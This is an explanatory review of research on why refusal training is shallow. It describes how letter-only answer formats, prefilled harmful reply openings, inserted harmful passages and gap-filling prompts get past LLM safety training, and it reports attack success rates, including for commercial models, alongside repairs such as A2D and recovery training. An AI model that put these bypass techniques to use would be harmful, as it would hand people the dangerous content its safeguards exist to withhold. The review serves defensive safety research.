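An answer format can suppress refusal even when the decoder excludes no tokens. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also rewrote each question as an open-ended one without answer options. Llama-3.1-8B answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B answered each eight times, both at temperature 0.7.

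In the multiple-choice version, the researchers instructed both models to answer with only a letter. They took the most probable next token from the full vocabulary, so the models could still have refused. The models almost never did, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended replies. Both models were about as accurate on the questions they had refused in open-ended replies as on the others.

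Further tests on Llama showed that the instruction to reply with only a letter was the main cause. When the prompt contained the question and options but no instruction, the probability of the token that usually opens Llama's refusals was about 0.5. Adding a sentence saying that this was a multiple-choice question left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and it made no difference whether the instruction came from the system or the user.

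Epifantsev and colleagues then computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. They measured how closely each question's activations aligned with this direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, the value fell from 0.11–0.12 without answer options to about 0.035 with them, close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen showed the same tendency more weakly, and it had few refused questions to measure.

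They also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. (Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text.) In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and that of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but refusal remained mostly suppressed. The refusal token's probability did not recover in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt contained the instruction to give only a letter.

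The instruction and the decoder therefore affect refusal separately. The instruction changes the probabilities that the model computes, and a restricted decoder then discards some of them. In the tests on Llama, the instruction reduced the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05. A decoder limited to four letters would have removed that token entirely in either case. A test that compares only the probabilities of the letters can't measure refusal, because it leaves out the refusal token.

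Such a test can still measure what a model knows, which is a legitimate use of WMDP, and a single letter usually helps a user much less than a written explanation. But the score does not show whether the model would give the same information or refuse in an ordinary conversation. Epifantsev and colleagues advise pairing multiple-choice tests with open-ended ones.

### Formats that leave room for refusal

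Designers of a fixed format can give the model a way to refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a feature that makes replies follow a data format chosen by the developer. A model that declines an unsafe request can return a separate refusal value instead of the data. OpenAI's guide, *Structured Outputs*, says a refusal may not match the developer's format, so software that uses the feature needs to handle refusals.

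An explicit option to refuse also helps with multiple-choice questions, though not in every model. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that many models that refuse an open-ended harmful request will answer it as a multiple-choice question with no safe option. Adding refusal as a fifth option cut the ASR from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose the new option just 2% of the time.

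Training on the format worked better for Llama. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. The ASR on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. An earlier attempt with only the harmful questions had taught it to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. The result fits the prediction that training on unfamiliar cases repairs refusal in similar ones. But the test covered one model and used the training format, so it does not show whether the repair carries over to other formats.

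## Replies whose opening the model did not write

Prefilling fixes the start of a model's reply, so the model has to continue words that it might never have written itself. Unlike an answer format, it doesn't restrict which tokens the model may choose after that. Developers use it for harmless purposes, such as making a reply begin in the right format, and several commercial services offer it. It is the simplest case of an autoregressive model continuing partial text that its safety training didn't cover. Models that nearly always refuse harmful requests when they write the whole reply often fail to refuse when the opening is prefilled.

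### How far into a reply safety training reaches

The idea of shallow alignment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained base models, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. For each request x they took a harmful answer y from another model and computed, at each position k,

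KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

which measures how much safety training has changed the prediction of the next token. The divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal. Starting from an empty reply, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% with two words of refusal and to 2.1% with a longer apology. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) just by making the first words likely. The chat models rely on a few fixed openings, and Llama-2's replies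 began with one of two phrases for 96.1% of the requests.

Harmful openings had the opposite effect. Starting the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer raised the Llama-2 chat model's attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and extending the opening to forty tokens raised it only to 57.0%.

### A two-stage model

A small calculation shows how a near-perfect refusal rate can coexist with these failures. Suppose that a model opens with a refusal with probability a, and that a reply which opens this way remains a refusal. Otherwise the model starts to comply, and turns back at each later sentence with probability r. In an ordinary run, a harmful answer of n sentences reaches its end with probability

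(1 − a) · (1 − r)ⁿ

If someone else supplies a compliant opening, the first factor disappears and (1 − r)ⁿ remains. For a = 0.99 and n = 10:

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.1% | 1% |
| Run that starts past the opening | 11% | 100% |

Ordinary tests measure a but reveal little about r. On 100 harmful prompts, the model with r = 0.2 would produce no completed harmful answer about 90% of the time, compared with about 37% for the model with r = 0. A much larger test could distinguish these two models, but it could not separate the effect of r from that of a. A model with a = 0.999 and r = 0 would complete about 0.1% of harmful answers in ordinary runs, as the model with r = 0.2 does, yet it would complete all of them once past the opening.

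If harmful answers were ten sentences long, Llama-2's 57.0% would correspond to an r of about 0.055. This r is only an average across requests, and the result would also be 57.0% if the model always switched to refusing on 43% of them and never on the others.

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, develop a more general version. They treat a reply as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. They treat refusal as an absorbing state, which a reply never leaves once it enters. They prove that enough fine-tuning makes a chosen refusal state nearly absorbing. But the proof assumes that every training step shifts probability toward staying in that state, so it can't explain why real training has so little effect on later tokens.

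### Why later tokens learn so little

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Human writers do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse, so the data for supervised fine-tuning contains no such examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model with a = 0.99 starts a harmful answer in only one of every hundred sampled replies, so training has little chance to raise r.

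Other explanations are based on gradients, including Lyu and colleagues' argument from autoregressive consistency. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and has no effect beyond them. Intuitively, a reward for the whole reply can favor one next token over another only if the choice can still change whether the reply is judged harmful. Once a reply is harmful enough to fail, stopping partway does not increase the reward.

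The preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the difference between preferred and rejected replies often lies mainly in the early tokens.

How developers run the training also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimization (DPO) with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at token positions 20 to 100 in 200 unsafe replies. Models trained in stages also resisted harmful openings better. Preference training can therefore affect tokens well past the opening, though it usually doesn't.

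### Training on replies that begin badly

The direct repair is to put the missing examples into the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal:

1. For half of the training examples, they left the reply empty, as in ordinary safety training.
2. For the other half, they began the reply with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer.
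3. They trained the model to continue with the refusal in both cases. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part.
4. They mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own replies, to keep its other behavior the same.

The method follows the same logic as DAgger, except that the harmful openings come from another model instead of from the learner's own mistakes. It reduced the ASR in every test:

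| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-optimized attack prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |

In the two-stage model, the result for forty tokens corresponds to raising r from about 0.055 to 0.27. The sampling result is also consistent with a higher r, because an unusual temperature can still produce a compliant first word, but the language model is now more likely to switch to refusing afterwards. The repair was weakest against optimized prompts, which change the request as well as making a compliant opening more likely.

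The repair had little effect on the model's general abilities. A later version of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) added more tests of ability. The model's win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. The repaired model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, the co-author Prateek Mittal calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

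### Where the repair stops working

Qi and colleagues tested openings no longer than those in their training data. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used openings of up to 2,500 tokens and checked whether a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61%. The version with recovery training wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest questions than the ordinary one (12.8% against 14.0%), so its gains did not come from a general increase in refusals. Averaged across models, those with recovery training refused about 40% of requests after 500 harmful tokens.

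The repair therefore still works on openings longer than those in Qi and colleagues' recipe, but it weakens as the openings get longer. This roughly matches the fourth prediction from exposure bias. The keyword test probably overstates the failures a little, since a model could change the subject or refuse in words the test doesn't look for.

Harmful text can also derail a reply when it is inserted after the opening. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage inside an otherwise safe refusal and let the model continue. The reply could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. Training only on harmful openings does not cover this case. Lyu and colleagues' training method tries several random positions for the passage, picks the one where the current model is most likely to continue the harm, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. This made the model more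 robust to such insertions and kept it competitive against harmful openings.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models continue harmful text even when their internal activations clearly distinguish it from harmless text. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and trained a linear classifier on the activations at that marker. The classifier separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The same kind of classifier did much worse on the activations at the last word the model had written.

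Two defenses use this without changing the weights. One inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write a few tokens on a separate branch, and ends the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. It restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens. Without the defense, the rate was already below 25% after 100 tokens. The other defense applies the classifier directly. It stopped nearly all harmful replies at every depth tested, even in models with weak safety training. The low r of these models is therefore a failure to use information they already contain, at least for the plainly harmful text in these tests.

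### Does reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, so it has more sentences in which to turn back. In the two-stage model with r = 0.2, doubling the number of sentences from ten to twenty cuts harmful completions from 11% to about 1%. With r = 0, the extra length makes no difference.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, started the replies of 32 open models with short openings that expressed willingness to help. The most forceful openings raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 41.4 percentage points in models that answered directly and by 34.6 points in models that reasoned first. Putting almost the same text at the end of the user's prompt raised it by only 5.0 and 2.8 points, so the text's position mattered far more than its wording. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the safest models, had an ASR of 35.2% on AdvBench when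 it answered directly and zero when it reasoned first.

Without a supplied opening, though, reasoning made several of the models less safe. On SORRY-Bench, the average rate of unsafe replies for four of them rose from 9.3% to 16.3%, partly because Li and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was. With a forceful opening, the reasoning of nine models was unsafe in 26.0% of cases on average and the final answer in 16.6%, so some replies had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer.

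Other reasoning models recover less often. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. When that reasoning came from the least safe model, the share of safe answers fell from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.2% to 35.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning). Safe openings had about as large an effect in the other direction, raising the least safe model's share from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the safest distilled model's reasoning.

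The safety of reasoning models can also depend on the first token they write. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked a refusal direction in the activations of DeepSeek's distilled models. The refusal signal was present while the models processed a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the first token they wrote, which was usually a word of agreement. Replacing that token with a single safety-related word cut the ASR on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Longer safety openings were not consistently better.

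A safe opening also makes models refuse more harmless questions. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to replace the opening word, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the smaller one. Fine-tuning the larger model to begin with a fixed safety phrase raised over-refusal to 74.8%. The trained token also gave less protection against optimized attack prompts, which succeeded 25.3% of the time against the larger model. A safe opening can therefore correct a reply that would have started badly, but it helps little when the model has misjudged the request.

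*ShallowDefend* (2026) assumes that a few positions in the reply will decide the outcome and aims to use better ones. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then an explicit decision. The trained model's divergence from the unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The defence no longer depends on a few words of apology, but someone who could also write the decision for the model might still bypass it.

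The results for commercial models are harder to interpret. In Li and colleagues' tests on AdvBench, a supplied opening raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Claude's service had a documented prefilling feature, so its low rate suggests that the model refused despite the opening. Some of the other services had no such feature, but Li and colleagues sent the text in the same message format, so GPT-5.2 may have treated it as an earlier message instead of the start of its own reply. Sonnet 4.5's result does not contradict the poor result for Sonnet 4, because Zhang and colleagues supplied actual harmful content, while Li and colleagues supplied mostly expressions of intent.

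### On-policy training

Peng and colleagues give the clearest comparison of training methods. They trained each of two distilled models in three ways: with supervised fine-tuning, with ordinary on-policy RL, and with RECAP, a form of RL that starts half of the safety replies from bad reasoning. That reasoning is either unsafe reasoning about a harmful request or overcautious reasoning about a harmless one. The model earns a reward only if it overrides the bad reasoning and ends with a good answer, and the training update covers only the tokens the model wrote. The table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT.

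| Training | 8B, own opening | 8B, harmful opening | 14B, own opening | 14B, harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond distillation | 42.2% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 50.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.5% | 42.5% | 14.6% | 40.9% |
| On-policy RL | 3.2% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 19.5% |
| RECAP | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

On-policy RL did much better than supervised training, even from openings not used in its training. One likely reason is that the untrained models answered so many requests unsafely, which gave ordinary RL plenty of half-harmful replies to learn from. A chat model that already refuses from its first word would not produce many of these. But RL still left a large gap between replies whose opening the model wrote and replies whose opening it did not. For the 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary RL and RECAP look identical in the usual test but differ tenfold when someone else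 writes the opening.

RECAP also avoided the usual increase in over-refusal. In the smaller model, the share of helpful answers on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 78.0% after ordinary RL, but was 91.9% after RECAP. RECAP also preserved mathematics scores. The harmful openings in the test came from a different model than those in training. The ASR stayed at 1.9% when Peng and colleagues replaced the smaller model's entire reasoning with unsafe text. On WildJailbreak, where the model wrote its own opening, the ASR was 11.3% after RECAP and 27.1% after ordinary RL.

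The model was less safe when every harmful training prompt came with a supplied opening of bad reasoning than when half did, apparently because it got no practice in starting replies safely itself. Supplying safe openings in training worked less well than supplying none, since the model could earn its reward by continuing them.

Training on a model's own replies also seems to help in other ways. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the model's behavior under one version of a prompt to correct its replies to another. This method beat supervised fine-tuning on jailbreaks and other safety problems in three model families, and it generalized better. The experiments changed the prompts but let the model write the openings of its replies, so they offer no direct evidence about r.

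## Infilling

Infilling fixes the text both before and after the gap the model fills, whereas a supplied opening fixes only the text before what the model writes. The new text has to follow from what comes before the gap and lead into what comes after it, and a refusal can rarely do both. Infilling is most familiar from code assistants, which usually run on autoregressive models, but nearly all the direct evidence on its safety comes from diffusion models.

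### How an autoregressive model fills a gap

Bavarian and colleagues rearranged training texts to put the middle last, so an autoregressive model has already read the suffix when it starts to fill the gap. In these texts, the end-of-text token also means that the middle has joined up with the suffix. If the model keeps writing without producing this token, the middle usually fits badly.

Bavarian and colleagues give an example in which the prefix introduces a narrator who liked only video games as a child, and the suffix explains how the narrator became interested in AI research. One possible middle describes how the narrator began to think about programs that could play the games. Another describes long days of play and skipped classes. Both follow well from the prefix, but only the first is a good infill, because it also leads naturally to the suffix. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via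 Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) argues that next-token training alone does not teach a model to plan a middle that connects to the suffix.

Models do learn to use the suffix, though. Bavarian and colleagues found that their models predicted the middle better when given both the prefix and the suffix than when given the prefix alone. Models can learn this skill with little extra compute during pretraining, but adding it later takes much more. They pretrained a model on 100 billion tokens without infilling, then tried 16 ways of fine-tuning it to infill. Only the most aggressive run, which used another 50 billion tokens, caught up with a model trained on infilling from the start.

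### Why a refusal does not fit

Consider a letter that begins "Thank you for inviting me to dinner" and ends "I look forward to seeing you on Friday", with a gap in between. Someone who usually declines invitations can't decline this one without contradicting the last sentence. If a is the prefix, s the suffix and m a possible middle, then

p(m | a, s) ∝ p(m | a) · p(s | a, m)

The first factor reflects how often the writer declines, and the second measures how likely the suffix is after a given middle. Suppose the writer declines 90% of invitations, and the closing sentence has a probability of 0.2 after an acceptance and 0.001 after a refusal. The products are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for accepting and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for declining, so given the closing sentence, the middle is an acceptance about 96% of the time.

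A stronger habit of declining helps, but more closing text can overcome it. A writer who declines 99.9% of invitations would still decline 83% of the time given the closing sentence. Adding a second closing sentence that favored acceptance just as strongly would reduce this to about 2%.

The formula describes an ideal model of text. A real infilling model learns the probabilities of the middle directly from documents, and safety training could change them. But ordinary refusal data consists of whole replies that start with an apology, and few documents contain an apology followed by the thing the writer just declined to provide. In a program, a sentence of apology would also stop the code from running. Supplied openings are effective because the model tends to continue the surrounding text consistently, and in infilling the text on both sides of the gap therefore influences what the model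 writes.

### Tests on code models

Few studies have directly tested the safety of infilling in code models. None seems to have measured refusal in the native mode, where the model receives the rearranged prefix and suffix. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024), for example, measures capability and mentions harmful software as a risk in its impact statement.

The closest test, *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary chat prompts to give 11 models 473 requests for malicious code. Some requests described the program openly, some avoided telltale words such as "attack", and 100 asked the model to complete existing malicious code. The table gives refusal rates.

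| Task | Average of 11 models | CodeLlama-13B | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | 60.8% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Description without telltale words | 28.4% | 18.6% | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| Completion of malicious code | 15.4% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 35.0% |

The middle row suggests that much of the large drop from the first row to the last may come from wording. Llama-3-8B even refused completions more often than the descriptions without telltale words.

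The completion rates are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Only 80 of the 100 completion prompts had a marked gap, and the missing piece averaged 3.8 lines. The judge counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines would be harmless on their own. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a newer collection that builds partly on RMCBench, separates requests for working software from requests for explanations, because a single refusal rate hides the difference between the two.

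Chat prompts are a realistic way to test infilling, because many assistants run on chat models that never learned a native infilling format. *Copilot Arena* (2025) found that better prompts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on filling gaps in code from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7.4% to 49%. But a model with a native infilling mode may behave differently in that mode, since refusal training normally uses the chat format.

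### Fixed text in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can infill without rearranging the text. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes infilling through the same mask interface as ordinary completion, without special tokens or extra training. The operator places masks in the gap, and the model uses the text on both sides at once.

Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, report that diffusion models can't fill gaps in a prompt if fine-tuning masked only the replies. They found that masking both prompts and replies fixed this, and conclude that the limit comes from training rather than the architecture.

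Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, tested how fixed text affects refusal in four diffusion models. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further preference training, and LLaDA-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model from the same family. Dream is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers started from an autoregressive one. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on 50 harmful requests, averaged over six decoding orders.

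| Model | No fixed text | Warning after the gap | Short harmful suffix | Short harmful suffix and compliant opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 3% | 36% | 73% | 90% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 2% | 25% | 72% | 93% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0% | 5% | 9% | 59% |
| Dream | 0% | 5% | 11% | 60% |

The most surprising result is in the second column, where a suffix warning about the harm the requested act would cause raised LLaDA's ASR twelvefold. This may be because such a warning, like the closing sentence of the letter, follows more naturally from an answer than from an apology. Dream and LLaDA-MoE were much less sensitive to a suffix alone. Dream's autoregressive origin can't be the whole reason, because LLaDA-MoE's developers trained it from scratch.

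The order of writing made some difference. Averaged over the models, the ASR with a short harmful suffix was 54% when the model wrote from right to left, starting next to the suffix, and 35–41% in the other five orders. With fixed text on both sides, left-to-right writing had the highest ASR, 90%, compared with 69% for right to left. The text next to where the model starts therefore seems to have the most influence.

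Mo and colleagues found the same problem in a commercial product, Mercury Edit 2, a closed diffusion model that offers infilling as a service. Its attack success rate was zero on two sets of harmful requests without fixed text, but 70% and 74% with fixed text on both sides of the gap.

### How deep refusal training goes in LLaDA

Jeung and colleagues measured how far safety training had changed LLaDA's predictions, adapting the test that revealed shallow alignment in autoregressive models. They took 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and had the base model, which had no safety training, write a harmful reply to each. They then rebuilt each reply one token at a time. At each step, they measured how far the safety-trained model's prediction for the next position to fill diverged from the base model's. They tested both the fine-tuned LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, filling positions from left to right,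 in order of confidence starting with the highest, and in random order.

In every order, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. In the random order, those early tokens can be anywhere in the reply, so the effect of safety training fades as harmful text accumulates, wherever that text is. A prompt with a gap in a harmful text starts the model in this later state.

### The A2D training rule

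Jeung and colleagues' repair, A2D, trains the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position in a harmful reply and the original token at every masked position in a safe one. The harmful set pairs harmful prompts with unsafe replies, while the retain set contains safe replies to both harmless and harmful prompts. Training masks each reply at a random rate, as LLaDA's ordinary training does.

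This is DAgger's approach again, with stopping as the expert's action in every partly harmful state. The rule changes only the training targets, so a training step uses as much computation as ordinary refusal training and about a third as much as the preference method in the comparison below. The paper's main text reports 30,000 training examples, but its appendix reports 3,021 (1,733 harmful and 1,288 safe).

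The end-of-text token was the best choice of the tokens tested. LLaDA already uses long runs of it as padding after short replies. A common word, a rarer word and a symbol new to the model gave similar protection, but they reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.2% to between 55.3% and 60.5%.

### Results

Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to three models that already had safety training and tested them on 160 HarmBench requests. They compared it with further refusal training, which used apologies as replies to harmful prompts from the same dataset, and with preference training on pairs of safe and harmful replies. The table gives the ASR.

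| Model | Further training | Direct requests | Supplied opening | Gap-filling prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| | Refusals | 5.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| | Preferences | 2.5% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| | A2D | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | None | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| | Refusals | 7.1% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| | Preferences | 11.0% | 57.3% | 72.5% |
| | A2D | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
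| Dream | None | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| | Refusals | 0.0% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| | Preferences | 0.0% | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| | A2D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Refusal training cut LLaDA's attack success rate on direct requests by about two thirds but hardly changed it when the model was asked to fill gaps in harmful text. Ordinary tests, which use direct requests, can miss this weakness. The clearest case is Dream, which answered almost no direct harmful requests but filled harmful gaps about as often as LLaDA did. Preference training did better than refusal training, probably because its data includes harmful replies, but only A2D trains the model on what to write in place of harmful text.

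Changing the decoding order made little difference to these results. Across five orders, the untreated models had an ASR of 77–88% on gap-filling prompts. With A2D, the rate was 0.6–1.3% for LLaDA, 1.9–3.8% for LLaDA-1.5 and zero for Dream. In LLaDA-1.5, A2D also kept divergence from the base model high throughout the reply in all three decoding orders measured earlier.

Jeung and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which the model fills in one missing sentence of an otherwise complete harmful reply. A2D brought the attack success rate close to zero in all three models. On Dream, the rate was exactly zero with A2D and above 60% with every other method.

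A2D was weaker against jailbreaks that rewrite the request and leave the whole reply to the model. It reduced LLaDA's attack success rate from 77.5% to 12.3% on one kind and from 56.5% to 16.7% on another. The 16.7% fell to about 13% when prompts discouraged the model from ending early.

The rates for untreated models vary widely between studies. On gap-filling prompts based on StrongREJECT, Jeung and colleagues measured 82.1% for LLaDA and 77.3% for Dream, while Wang and colleagues measured 8.6% and 3.8% with the same kind of prompt. Chance can't explain a difference this large, so the judge or the generation settings must have a large effect. Mo and colleagues' results for LLaDA are closer to the higher figure. The comparisons between training methods are more trustworthy than any single rate, because Jeung and colleagues used the same test for each method.

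The benefit may also depend on how strongly a developer applies the method. *MaskForge* (2026) describes a separate implementation of A2D that was tuned to preserve the model's usefulness, even though this meant only a moderate reduction in ASR.

### Over-refusal and capability

A2D cost little on standard tests of ability:

| Model | General knowledge and reasoning | Mathematics and science | Programming |
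|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

Further refusal training did more damage, lowering Dream's score in the second column to 46.9.

The results on over-refusal are less clear. Jeung and colleagues report that models with A2D answered every harmless question in XSTest. But *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured an over-refusal rate of 33% on the same test for Dream without A2D. A2D is unlikely to have removed so many refusals, so the two studies probably scored the replies differently.

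Jeung and colleagues' second test used the 70 longest prompts from a set of harmless requests that look harmful. LLaDA answered 55.7% of them before A2D and 47.1% after, or six fewer prompts. Dream fell from 14.3% to 12.9%, while LLaDA-1.5 improved from 45.7% to 54.3%. With so few prompts, these changes could all be due to chance. Further refusal training cut LLaDA's rate to 25.7%, a much clearer drop.

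In all these tests the model writes whole replies, so they don't measure how often A2D leaves a harmless gap empty. A historian's account of a chemical attack or a security tool's code may resemble the harmful replies used in training, and a user could reasonably want help filling in a missing paragraph or function.

### Does A2D generalize or only cover more cases?

A2D's training masks harmful replies at random positions and at every rate, so it includes harmful text with gaps. This also explains A2D's robustness to decoding order, because filling in a harmful reply in any order produces partly masked versions of it. Much of the improvement therefore comes from training on the kinds of input that infilling and different decoding orders produce.

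The single-sentence test does require some generalization, because random masking scatters the gaps. In a reply of 200 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to mask 20 of them, and only 181 of these leave one unbroken gap, so training would practically never produce one. A2D also worked on harmful requests from four test sets that did not supply its training data.

Jeung and colleagues suggest that A2D in effect teaches the model to classify its context. If h is the probability that the visible text is harmful, then

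p(end-of-text token) ≈ h

p(any other token v) ≈ (1 − h) · p_ordinary(v)

where p_ordinary is the model's usual prediction. On this view, A2D should work in any arrangement of gaps as long as the model recognizes the text as harmful. It would also explain why disguised requests still succeed more often than gaps in plainly harmful text. But this is an interpretation of the training objective, and the experiments do not test it separately.

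Lyu and colleagues provide a cleaner test of transfer, using an autoregressive model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, then measured its attack success rate after inserting 50 harmful tokens either at the start of the reply or inside a refusal.

| Training | Harmful opening | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
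| Recovery from inserted passages | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on openings prevented most failures later in the reply, but fewer than training on inserted passages did. Recovery therefore transfers to new positions, though not completely. Transfer from inserted passages to openings is less informative, because a randomly placed passage can also fall at or near the start.

A model's ability to fill gaps can depend heavily on the format it was trained on. In Bavarian and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on gaps made of whole lines solved 1.5% of gaps that started and ended at arbitrary characters, while a model trained on arbitrary gaps solved 32.1%. Another model, trained with the suffix always before the prefix, solved 58.6% of single-line gaps in that order but only 2.3% in the reverse order, although the information was the same. Refusal may be less sensitive to format, but a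 developer can't assume that it carries over to a new one. A stricter test of A2D would leave one class of gaps out of training, such as those near the end of a reply, and check whether the model still stops there.

The rule also works in autoregressive models when the harmful text comes first. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to end the text after a harmful opening. This cut the ASR with supplied openings from 47.5% for Qwen and 46.3% for Llama to zero. They did not test either model on filling gaps followed by a suffix.

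### What the user receives

An end-of-text token stops the reply in a chat, but when a model fills a gap, the program may remove the token and show the surrounding text with nothing in between. This withholds the harmful content, but the user gets no explanation. If the gap was harmless, the user couldn't tell whether the model had refused, the software had failed, or the model had judged that nothing was missing. Openly harmful requests can also go unexplained, because A2D models may end the reply before writing a word.

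Software could use the probability of the end-of-text token to show a notice that the model has declined to fill a gap. Jeung and colleagues tested a related use in LLaDA-1.5. They checked the first position of the reply after a single prediction and stopped generation if the token's probability was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, refusals were six times faster, and the model wrongly refused 1.6% of XSTest questions. At 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more wrong refusals.

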